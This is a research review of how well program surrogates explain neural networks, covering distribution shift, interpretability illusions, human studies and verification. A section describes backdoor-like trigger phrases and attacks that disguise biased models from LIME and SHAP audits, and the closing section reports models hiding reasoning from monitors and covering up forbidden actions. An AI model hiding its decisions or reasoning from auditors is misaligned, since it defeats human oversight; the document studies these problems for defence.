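Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict Californian house prices using data from the middle 80% of incomes, then fitted a linear formula to imitate the network. The formula's fidelity, measured as R-squared against the network's predictions, was about 0.65 within that range and almost the same for the top tenth of incomes, but only 0.289 for the bottom tenth. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to the network behaving less linearly there. But R-squared also falls if the network's predictions vary less within a group, so the score alone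 doesn't show how much the absolute disagreement grew.

The formula predicted prices better than the network in the top tenth, although it did worse in the middle range. Stable fidelity therefore does not show that the network is still reliable.

### Two bounds on the new error

Let $e_D$ be the share of inputs from $D$ on which the program and the network disagree, and $e_{D'}$ the same share for a new distribution $D'$. The standard bounds are

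$$e_{D'} \le e_D + \mathrm{TV}(D, D') \qquad \text{and} \qquad e_{D'} \le k\,e_D$$

$\mathrm{TV}(D, D')$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $D$ and $D'$ give to the same set of inputs. The inputs on which the program and the network disagree form one such set, so their total probability cannot rise by more than this distance between $D$ and $D'$. The other bound holds if no input is more than $k$ times as likely under $D'$ as under $D$, because the total probability of the disagreements then grows by at most a factor of $k$.

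Suppose a program gets only February wrong. If all twelve months are equally common, $e_D$ is 8.3%. If February's share of questions then rises to half, the distance is 0.417 and $k$ is 6. Both bounds are 50%, which equals the new error. If the program got only September wrong instead, its error would fall to 4.5% after the same shift, but both bounds would still be 50% because they allow for the worst placement of the mistakes.

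The two bounds can also differ widely. This table assumes that the program disagrees with the network on 0.5% of inputs from $D$:

| Change | Distance | $k$ | Bound from distance | Bound from $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.0099 | 100 | 1.5% | 50% |
| Half the inputs disappear and the rest double | 0.5 | 2 | 50.5% | 1% |
| A tenth of inputs are new | 0.1 | none | 10.5% | none |
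| All inputs are new | 1 | none | over 100% | none |

Neither bound helps with inputs that never occur in $D$. No finite $k$ exists for them, and the distance bound in effect counts them all as mistakes.

The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) warns that the distance tends to be very large and is also hard to estimate from samples. For example, two samples of 10,000 random 20-digit numbers will almost certainly have no number in common. Comparing them directly would give a distance of 1, even though both come from the same distribution.

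The value of $k$ depends on the density ratio, which is an input's frequency in $D'$ divided by its frequency in $D$. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes that this ratio has a fixed upper limit or that researchers know it exactly. A researcher who knows the ratio can estimate the error on $D'$ from test results on $D$ by weighting each result by its input's ratio. This doesn't work for inputs absent from $D$ either, because there are no results to weight.

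Surrogates have one advantage over most machine learning models because they only have to match the network, which computes the same function unless someone retrains or replaces it. In many other applications, the correct answer for a given input changes when the distribution of inputs does, which adds another source of error.

Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee a match on unseen inputs. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*. Given any three different yes/no functions on an infinite set of inputs, at least two must give the same answer on each input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If all the recorded inputs come from that overlap, the records are the same whichever of the two functions the network computes. Any program built from them will be wrong for at least one of the two, and collecting more records from the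 overlap does not help.

The argument applies to programs built only from the network's inputs and outputs. The weights determine the network's output on every input, so examining them could in principle reveal which of the two functions the network computes.

### How a preference for short programs can backfire

Researchers often assume that the shortest program that fits the records is the most likely to hold elsewhere. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give an example in which this assumption fails. Suppose that a network answers yes if a string consists of some zeros followed by equally many ones, and that $D$ contains every string of up to four symbols. Only `01` and `0011` qualify, so a lookup with two entries matches the network perfectly:

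```
return s in {"01", "0011"}
```

So does a program for the general rule:

```
n = len(s) // 2
return n > 0 and s == "0"*n + "1"*n
```

The lookup is 26 characters long and the general rule is 50. Both have perfect fidelity on $D$, so any penalty on length favours the lookup. But the lookup returns no for `000111` and every longer string of this kind.

Average agreement might not reveal the problem. The lookup differs from the network on only three of the 2,016 strings of five to ten symbols, so their agreement is 99.85%. But the lookup never outputs yes on these strings, so its kappa is zero.

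Widening the task eventually solves this problem. To match the network on strings of up to eight symbols, the lookup needs four entries and 48 characters, which is still shorter than the general rule. For strings of up to ten symbols, the lookup needs 62 characters, and the general rule becomes the shorter program. The general rule is longer than the original lookup, but it works at every length.

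The preference for short programs does have a sound basis on $D$ itself. There are few short programs, so one that fits many random inputs is unlikely to have done so by luck. Yang and colleagues use a standard bound for a program of $\ell$ bits that fits $n$ random inputs without a mistake:

$$e_D \le \frac{\ell \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. At eight bits per character, the lookup is about 210 bits long. If it fits 10,000 random inputs, its error on $D$ is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. The bound doesn't cover inputs from any other distribution, so it gives no reason to trust the lookup on longer strings.

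A network can also learn a shortcut that its surrogate lacks. Yang and colleagues trained transformers to evaluate expressions such as `add(square(double(2)), 1)` by writing out every step. In one experiment, the final answer equalled one of the intermediate values in every training example. The network was 100% accurate on expressions where the two values were still equal. When they differed, its accuracy fell to 7.0%, and it gave the intermediate value 92.7% of the time. A program that did the arithmetic correctly would therefore match this network almost perfectly on the first kind of expression but on only 7% of the second.

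### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether a simplified copy of a network still matches the original on new inputs. They trained small transformers on strings of brackets of 20 types, nested at most ten deep. The network has to predict which bracket closes next. They scored only predictions for brackets that close at least ten positions after opening.

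One test set contained bracket structures from the training data but with different types of bracket. For example, `([])` and `{()}` have the same structure. Other test sets contained new structures or deeper nesting. The strings with familiar structures were short, so Friedman and colleagues tested the short strings with new structures separately from the long ones. The networks were almost perfect on familiar and new structures but only about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

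An attention head in the second layer finds the opening bracket that needs closing. Its queries and keys are lists of 32 numbers. Friedman and colleagues simplified this head in three ways:

- they kept only the directions in which the queries and keys vary most, which they found with singular value decomposition
- they grouped the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster
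- they made the head attend only to the token with the highest score, which they call one-hot attention.

The directions and clusters came from 1,000 training strings. With only four directions, the simplified network made the same predictions as the original on nearly 100% of familiar structures. On new structures, its predictions differed considerably from those of the original, which remained almost perfect. Clustering produced a similar gap.

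The simplified representations capture whether a bracket's depth is odd or even but blur the exact depth, so on new structures the simplified head tends to choose a position that is off by an even number of places. The odd-even distinction is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour in easy cases but not in harder ones.

One-hot attention failed in the opposite direction. It matched the original network closely on familiar and new structures but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, so anyone who studied it would overestimate the network's accuracy there. A correct program for matching brackets would be even more misleading, because it would agree with the network almost perfectly on new structures but on only about 75% of predictions at greater depths.

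Program extraction involves steps similar to those used to simplify these networks, although the simplified networks are not themselves programs. MIPS converts clusters of hidden states into whole numbers, and many readable programs fetch a single token where the network takes a weighted average. The results suggest that both steps can look exact on $D$ but fail outside it.

Friedman and colleagues found smaller gaps in a more realistic setting. They trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character of Java functions and then reduced the queries and keys of one head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification ($p \le 0.005$), although each test compared averages from only three trained models. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no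 visible gap.

The largest gap came from a head that helps the model repeat a word from earlier in the function and appears to be part of an induction circuit. Reducing the head's queries and keys from 64 dimensions to 16 cut agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. The gaps were smaller for spaces and keywords, perhaps because the model can predict those from nearby text.

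Choosing the directions from more varied data might narrow the gaps, but Friedman and colleagues doubt that it would always close them. A feature can matter for unfamiliar inputs yet account for little of the variation in the network's internal numbers, so a method that keeps only the largest sources of variation would drop it even if the data included it.

### Many networks, one familiar behaviour

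In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) examined how much networks that behave alike on familiar inputs can differ on other inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets are valid. Every valid training string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, properly nested, and every invalid one had unequal numbers. The networks could therefore succeed by counting brackets or by checking the nesting, and all of them reached at least 99% accuracy on strings similar to those in training.

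Li and colleagues then tested the networks on strings with equal numbers of brackets in the wrong order. The last two strings in this table are of that kind:

| String | Equal numbers | Properly nested | Starts with an opening bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | yes | yes |
| `(()))` | no | no | yes |
| `())(` | yes | no | yes |
| `))((` | yes | no | no |

Some networks accepted nearly all the new strings, as a counting rule would, and others rejected nearly all of them. A smaller group accepted strings that began with an opening bracket. A program that counts brackets would match all 270 networks on at least 99% of familiar strings, but on the new strings it would match some networks almost always and others almost never.

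Networks in the smaller group do have a short surrogate. A program that requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and an opening bracket at the start, should match them on both familiar and new strings. But a search that used only familiar strings would not favour this program over a shorter one that only checks the counts.

Looking inside the networks helped predict their behaviour. In some of them, an attention head distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened from all other positions. Networks with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on new strings, and Li and colleagues needed only familiar strings to find the head. A similar clue helped predict the behaviour of 79 networks that turn English statements into questions.

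Ablation, which disables part of a network to see what changes, was a poorer guide. When Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on new strings changed substantially. The two effects had a correlation of only 0.24. In networks with one common type of nesting head, removing the attention patterns improved performance on new strings. A quarter of these heads also switched to favouring the opposite positions on new strings.

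A network may therefore still perform well on $D$ without a particular head but need that head on other inputs, perhaps because its backup mechanisms work only on familiar inputs. This limits what we can conclude when benchmark scores stay stable after programs replace attention heads.

Li and colleagues suggest that internal clues could provide something like an engineering tolerance, a stated limit beyond which a device may fail. Their method needs many networks trained on the same task and a known set of possible rules, neither of which is available to someone who wants to understand a single large language model.

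### Rare inputs and deliberate deception

A behaviour that occurs on very few inputs barely affects average fidelity. Suppose a network approves any payment request containing a certain phrase, and one request in a million contains it. A program that lacks this rule but otherwise matches the network still agrees with it on at least 99.9999% of requests.

If a behaviour occurs with probability $p$, then $n$ random tests all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. If the phrase appears in about one request in a million, a test on 10,000 requests has only about a 1% chance of including it, and raising that chance to 95% would take about three million requests.

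The length penalty also discourages rare rules. Adding the phrase rule raises fidelity by at most one millionth. If the rule takes 100 bits, the search will include it only when the penalty $\lambda$ is below $10^{-8}$ per bit. But an attacker who knows the phrase can put it in every request. That makes $k$ a million, and the error can rise from one in a million to 100%.

A model's owner can also mislead a surrogate on purpose. LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation tools, explain a single decision by altering the input many times and fitting a simple formula to the model's answers. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, noticed that the altered inputs look quite different from real ones. They built models of the form

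$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ is a biased rule and $\psi$ is a harmless one. For two datasets about crime, $f$ used only race. For a dataset about loans, it used only gender. The harmless rule used an unrelated feature, and a standard classifier learned to tell real inputs from altered ones.

The first two columns of figures show how often the attack displaced the sensitive feature from the top of the explanation. The last two show how often the disguised model gave the biased rule's answer on real data:

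| Data | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Agreement, LIME attack | Agreement, SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Crime by community | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loans | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

In the attack on LIME, the models stayed fully biased on real people, while the explanations attributed their decisions almost entirely to the unrelated feature. The attack on SHAP was less effective because it required making the models somewhat less biased on real data. Both attacks also depend on recognising the altered inputs reliably, and those designed for LIME did not work against SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence.

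In these attacks, the explanation tools fit their formulas to artificial inputs, and people then rely on those formulas for real inputs. The formulas can match the model well on the artificial inputs without revealing the model's bias. Program synthesis can have the same weakness. For example, TREPAN generates new inputs by drawing each feature separately, so a dishonest owner might be able to detect its queries too.

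### Remedies and their limits

The most obvious remedy is to build and test the surrogate on a wider range of inputs. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists several versions of this for tools that break a network's activity into simpler features. They include retraining on unfamiliar data, training on text the model generated, and giving unusual examples more weight. For program surrogates, wider sampling could have replaced the lookup with the general rule. But it usually makes the program longer and is unlikely to include a phrase that occurs once in a million requests.

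Researchers can instead search for inputs on which the program and the network disagree. Programs that control something, such as a car, reach some of these inputs automatically, because their mistakes take them into new states. For other tasks, researchers can search efficiently by writing several programs that all fit the known data and querying the network where the programs differ. In the bracket experiment, `())(` and `))((` are enough to distinguish the three rules. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about gender in machine translation. A model might respond to gender directly or use a person's profession as a proxy. Both explanations fit the observed behaviour, so researchers can only decide between them by testing unfamiliar inputs for which they predict different results.

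*Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers should study AI training, recommends tests that preserve the proposed mechanism and break competing shortcuts. It also recommends random baselines, because common measures of faithfulness can mislead on unfamiliar data. A targeted search covers only the alternatives someone has thought of, and finding no disagreement does not prove that none exists.

An equivalence check would show whether the surrogate matches the network on every input in the check's domain. For some simple programs, a finite test is enough. Yang and colleagues cite a result for finite automata: if two automata with at most $q$ states agree on all strings of up to $2q-2$ symbols, they agree on all strings. For ten states and a two-symbol alphabet, this means checking 524,286 non-empty strings, which a computer can do easily. For 30 states, there are more than $10^{17}$ strings,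 too many to list in practice.

The result applies to a network only if someone can show that the network behaves like an automaton of limited size. For richer languages, including full C-RASP, no algorithm can compute how long the test strings need to be from the size of the two programs. Failed decompilation doesn't establish a sufficient length either, because it leaves the network's behaviour on longer inputs unknown.

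When none of this is possible, the builder can state where the surrogate is meant to apply. *Surrogate Fidelity* recommends tying every fidelity score to a particular dataset and claim. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) keeps the distribution used to fit a surrogate separate from the one used to evaluate it, and measures fidelity at different distances from the input that the surrogate explains. A program can also reject inputs outside its scope. The program for 31-day months could return an error for anything other than the twelve month names, including misspellings such as "Febuary" and "Janury".

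Enforcing the scope is harder when no simple list defines the task. A builder could train a classifier to recognise unfamiliar inputs, much as Slack and colleagues did to hide bias, but that would add another hard-to-read model. The classifier would also miss changes in how often familiar inputs occur. In the payment example, a request with the secret phrase might look ordinary in every other way, in which case the program would accept it as within scope and give the wrong answer.

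## What the program makes understandable and what it leaves out

Someone who has read a short, faithful program may understand the network well enough on that task for one purpose but not for another. They might want to predict the network's outputs by hand, find systematic errors in them, change the rule, or prove that certain outputs never occur. Researchers have tested hand prediction most thoroughly, although mostly with rules that were not extracted from a network.

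### Predicting outputs by hand

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how the size of a rule set affects the people who use it. The rules described which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. Participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked a given recommendation, or decided whether changing one fact would change the recommendation. The rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines. Other versions varied how many new concepts the rules defined and how often conditions recurred.

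Each extra line added about one second to the time needed for a correct answer, and each new concept added about six seconds. The effect of lines was statistically significant in only one of the two settings, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which one. Accuracy depended more on the kind of question than on size, which had no significant effect. In the experiments on size, the odds of correctly judging the effect of a changed fact were about a fifth to a quarter of the odds of correctly predicting a recommendation.

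These results come from people who were already good at the task. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 participants but analysed only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. They also told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder questions probably led to slower answers rather than more errors.

A library shortens a program surrogate by naming longer pieces of code, but new names can slow readers down. When Lage and colleagues named a recurring condition and defined it on its own line, participants took 8 to 13 seconds longer than when the condition was written out in place. Someone who already knew the names might well be faster, but a program that shrinks from 20 lines to five by calling unfamiliar functions is not necessarily easier to follow.

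Accuracy falls when people have to apply a rule many times in a row. *Choosing Complexity* (2026) uses a task from a 2020 study by Oprea, in which people see a series of random letters and follow a rule for which letter to type in response to each. Over 20 steps, people make more mistakes with more complex rules. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time would complete all 20 without a mistake only about 82% of the time. A program with a loop is therefore harder to run by hand than its length suggests.

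The size and arrangement of rules also affect how easily people understand them. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes an experiment by Huysmans and colleagues with seven sizes of rule, in which people took longer as complexity rose. It also reports that Lakkaraju and colleagues found separate if-then rules easier to interpret than a chain of if-then-else rules. In a chain, each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, so the reader has to keep track of them.

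A formula can stop being helpful while it is still small. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 1,250 people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a linear formula. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments shown.

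People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing its predictions, and those who saw the eight-feature formula were worst, behind even those who saw no formula. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned the analysis of the eight-feature group, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the result was repeated.

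As far as participants knew, all these rules were the system itself. With a surrogate, a reader can predict the program perfectly and still be wrong about the network. *ReShap* (2026) asked 50 people to work out which action a decision tree would take in the game MsPacman. The tree is a surrogate for a neural network but plays better than the network, so the two must sometimes choose different actions. The experiment used only one tree, so it provides no evidence about the effect of the tree's size.

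*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested how well people learn the rule an AI system uses to classify time series when the explanations they see are 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. In the two most accurate conditions, 14 and 17 participants could state the rule, compared with 4 and 2 in the others. Participants apparently coped with a few errors but not with many. The scoring was generous, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct. Some participants' ability to state the rule also did not match their ability to predict from it.

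Because studies with human participants are slow and expensive, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) instead measures the time and memory a program needs to run. Researchers can compare many programs this way once they have translated them into a common language. However, defining a new concept adds almost nothing to a program's time or memory use, while it slowed Lage's participants by several seconds. VIPER's 769-node tree for Pong is far larger than any rule set of known size in the human studies, so there is little basis for calling it readable just because it is a tree.

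### Finding systematic errors

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether seeing a formula helps people notice its mistakes. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. One of the test apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the formula valued it at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. Participants who saw the formula corrected the inflated price less than participants who saw only the prediction, even though the cause of the error was on their screen.

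Two further experiments suggest that this happened because the details of the formula distracted people from the apartment. When participants estimated the prices themselves before seeing the model, those with a visible formula became better at correcting the model's mistakes. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

These participants were members of the public judging twelve apartments, not engineers with time to examine the formula. For engineers, the best evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who used a sparse model's list circuit to correctly predict where the model would fail. But they had chosen a simple circuit in a model designed to be easy to read.

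### An audit with planted flaws

Liu and Yang tested error-finding on a larger scale in their audit of stroke models. They trained four kinds of model to predict each of two outcomes, giving eight clean models, and made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients. Another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that drowsiness, for example, lowered a patient's predicted risk. The third had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point, such as age 69.

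GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each, using only their predictions. The prompt named these three general kinds of problem but did not mention that anyone had planted flaws. Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before the first run. On average, GPT-6 Astra's formulas matched every kind of model better than the analyst's did:

| Kind of model | R-squared, GPT-6 Astra | R-squared, analyst | Mean error in log-odds, GPT-6 Astra | Mean error in log-odds, analyst |
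|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 | 0.302 |

An explainable boosting machine adds up a separate curve for each input and for a few pairs of inputs. Gradient-boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Liu and Yang had expected the tree models, rather than the neural networks, to be the hardest to describe.

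GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on the same model always agreed, so it found 23 of the 24 flaws (95% confidence interval 80% to 99%), missing only the reversal with the smallest effect. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24, but they wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors.

The language model also reported many problems that nobody had planted, averaging 10 per run on flawed models and 17 on clean ones. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed their test. Most of these described something that was in the model but too small to pass, such as a minor step in a tree-based model. About 15% of the checkable reports described something Liu and Yang could not find. The language model nearly always put the planted flaw at the top of its list, but it also listed problems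 for clean models, so a top ranking does not show that a model is flawed. A user would still have to test each report against the model, which a program can do without data on patients' outcomes.

The language model found the flaws by querying the models, and nobody asked clinicians to look for them in either set of formulas, so the audit does not show that the formulas themselves made the flaws visible. Liu and Yang describe a typical 128-term formula as something that can be tested, not something a clinician reads at a glance.

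How readable it is depends on the question. Calculating one patient's risk may be tedious but manageable, because terms for absent symptoms are zero. Finding out whether drowsiness raises the risk is harder, because drowsiness can appear in several terms. Suppose that a formula contains

$$0.8 \times \text{drowsy} \;-\; 1.1 \times \text{drowsy} \times \text{aspirin}$$

Drowsiness then raises the log-odds by 0.8 for patients who had not taken aspirin and lowers them by 0.3 for those who had. A reader who looked only at the first term would wrongly conclude that drowsiness raises the log-odds for both groups. GPT-6 Astra's formulas typically contain about 25 such products of variables, while the analyst's contain only two.

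The analyst's 42-term formula is easier to read for this reason, but an auditor who relied on it could miss most of the planted subgroups. A sensible compromise might be to have software search the long formula and show people only the parts relevant to their question, but this would also need testing on people.

A faithful account of a model can still be inaccurate about the world. The clean models yielded 601 unexpected relationships between patients' characteristics and their outcomes. Of these, 11% held in later patients, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of inputs. Much of what a reader learns from such a formula is therefore noise the model picked up in training.

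### Changing the rule

Programs are easy to edit, and the scheduling programs in *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) show how this could be useful in a factory. One program chooses the next job using one of three familiar rules: most work remaining, fewest steps remaining, or shortest next step. Two conditions determine which rule applies, each based on a weighted sum of five measures, such as the share of free machines.

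A manager could replace one of the three rules in seconds and know exactly which branch had changed. Changing a weight from 1.20 to 0.60 is just as easy, but its effect is much harder to foresee because it depends on the other four measures. Hu and colleagues leave studies with human users to future work. They searched for programs that schedule well rather than programs that imitate a network, so the manager would be editing the system in use.

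Editing a surrogate has no effect on its network. If someone raised the $150,000 threshold in Tey and Jiang's house-buying program to $200,000, Gemini would still give the same advice. The edit matters only if the program replaces the network or someone can make a corresponding change to the weights. Replacing the network can worsen performance. For example, the readable racing programs of Verma, Murali and colleagues were slower than the network they imitated. Once a program replaces the network, its fidelity to that network matters less than how well it does the job.

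### What a proof covers

The house-buying program never recommends a house that costs $150,000 or more. This follows from a single condition in the code. For more complicated programs, software tools can often prove such properties automatically. Whether such a proof also applies to the network depends on how the program and the network are connected.

The simplest arrangement is to deploy the program itself, so that the proof covers the system in use. VIPER's trees were small enough for a solver, so Bastani and colleagues could verify them, and the trees could then control the game directly.

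Another arrangement keeps the network and uses the program as a shield, as in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper by Zhu and colleagues. Let $S$ be a set of safe states, and let $T(s, a)$ be the state that follows when the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose someone has proved that the program $g$ never leaves $S$ once it is there. The combined controller then chooses

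$$a = \begin{cases} h(s) & \text{if } T(s, h(s)) \in S \\ g(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $h$ is the network. If the system starts in $S$, it stays there whatever the network proposes.

For example, a tank must never hold more than 100 litres and loses 5 litres a minute through a drain. The program adds no water. At 96 litres, the network proposes adding 8, which would leave 99 after a minute, so the shield allows it. At 98 litres, the same proposal would leave 101, so the shield uses the program instead and the level falls to 93. The proof depends on $T$ being correct. If the drain is blocked, the action the shield allows at 96 litres raises the level to 104.

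A shield works even if the program is a poor surrogate for the network. For example, a program that adds no water keeps the tank safe, even though it may almost never agree with the network. The shield therefore makes the combined system safer without showing how the network decides.

A proof about the program also covers an unshielded network if the two are provably equivalent on the relevant inputs. For numerical outputs, they only need to be close. If $|g(x) - h(x)| \le \eta$ for every input in the domain and the program's output never exceeds $c - \eta$, then the network's output never exceeds $c$. High average fidelity is not enough, because the bound must hold for every input. The mimic programs of Bjørner and colleagues meet the stricter condition, but only for the finite set of inputs given to the solver.

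A measured disagreement rate gives a statistical guarantee even without a proof that the program and the network are equivalent. If the program never breaks a rule and disagrees with the network on a share $e$ of inputs, the network can break the rule on at most a share $e$. For Tey and Jiang's program, the confidence interval allows a disagreement rate of up to about 21%, so Gemini could recommend houses at or above the program's limit in up to about a fifth of cases. Even a much closer match would not protect against someone who deliberately chose the rare inputs on which the network fails.

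### When the program is wrong about the network

Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models*, makes the more basic objection that an explanation is wrong about the model wherever the two disagree. If a program matches 93% of a bank's 10,000 loan decisions, it gives a false account of about 700 of them, and an applicant who receives a false account may have no way to tell. If the program matched every decision, the bank could use it instead of the network.

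The usual reply is to declare a scope. If a program is meant to describe only personal loans below $20,000, it isn't wrong about mortgages. This is a good answer to disagreements between the program and the network outside the scope, but it doesn't address those inside it.

For these decisions, a program has an advantage over an explanation in words because the bank can run it beside the network on each application. If their outputs differ, the bank knows that the program does not explain the decision and can pass the case to a person. This catches the visible errors, but even when the outputs match, the network may have reached its answer for a different reason.

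### The same answers for different reasons

In the loan example, suppose the applicants in the bank's records who earn more than $30,000 are exactly those who have held a job for more than five years. The programs `income > 30000` and `years_in_job > 5` then give identical answers on all the records. If both match the network perfectly, their fidelity and length give little reason to prefer one. But a rejected applicant would conclude from the first that they should find better-paid work, and from the second that they should stay in their current job.

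A closely related problem in predictive modelling is that several models can predict almost equally well while relying on different features. Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001. Vidal and Ferry see it as an opportunity, because a developer can choose an accurate model that is also simple or fair.

The same freedom is riskier when the program is meant to explain a network that stays in use. A bank could publish the surrogate with the most acceptable reasons, even though the network relied on something else. Testing the network on applicants with high incomes and short careers would help distinguish the two explanations. Where such tests are impossible, the honest course is to publish both programs.

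A program that passes these tests may still not describe the network's mechanism. *Pando* (2026) trains language models to follow decision trees on questions such as whether to buy a car. The researchers chose the trees, each of which depends on at most four facts about the case, so they know the correct rule exactly. They still do not claim that the trained models represent their rules as trees. A model could follow the same rule with a set of weighted votes, for example.

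The difference matters for editing the weights or monitoring a particular step in the computation, but it may not matter for predicting answers to the same kind of question.

### Replacing networks or investigating them

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed going much further in replacing networks with programs. They argue that powerful AI should run only as code with a machine-checked proof of safety, and that this code would generally not be a neural network. They think networks are valuable because they learn well, and that this ability comes from "their differentiability, not from their inscrutability". A small change in the weights causes a small, measurable change in the error, so training can improve a network step by step, whereas a search through programs has to jump from one program to another. Once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary software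 could run it.

Their plan has four steps: discover the algorithm, specify what the code must do, write the code, and prove that it meets the specification. A language model might write the code from what it knows, or another AI might extract it from the network's weights. People would still control the specification. A short, simple program can check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it.

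This proposal avoids several of the objections above. If the code replaces the network, a disagreement between them does not make the code a false explanation, and the proof covers the system people use. AI has also become much better at finding proofs since 2023.

Tegmark and Omohundro expected verified code to replicate a network's abilities without loss of performance, but extraction has proved harder. Their expectation is plausible for a task such as binary addition, where MIPS produced a short program and a tool verified it. For control tasks and language models, the programs so far have usually been less capable than the network, covered only a small part of it, or been too long to read. Writing the specification is another obstacle. Correct addition can be formally defined in one line, but nobody has a formal definition of good medical advice, and people often use a neural network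 because they cannot write down the rule.

The largest interpretability teams now focus less on complete explanations. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it could test directly. A year later, Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic.

Lindsey gives urgent practical reasons for the change. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss signs of trouble. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside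 them. Lindsey adds that it has been hard to give complete accounts of a model's mechanisms, and that translating its internal activity into text is easier but not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

The two positions are less opposed than they look, because Tegmark and Omohundro want to replace the network eventually, while Lindsey's team has to deal with the networks that companies already use. Program surrogates are only partly suited to studying those existing networks, because their builders have to choose a task in advance, and a model's most worrying behaviour may occur in a situation that nobody thought to include. After an incident, however, investigators know which kind of input to study. They could build a surrogate for that narrow case and use it to work out which changes to the situation would have made the model act differently.
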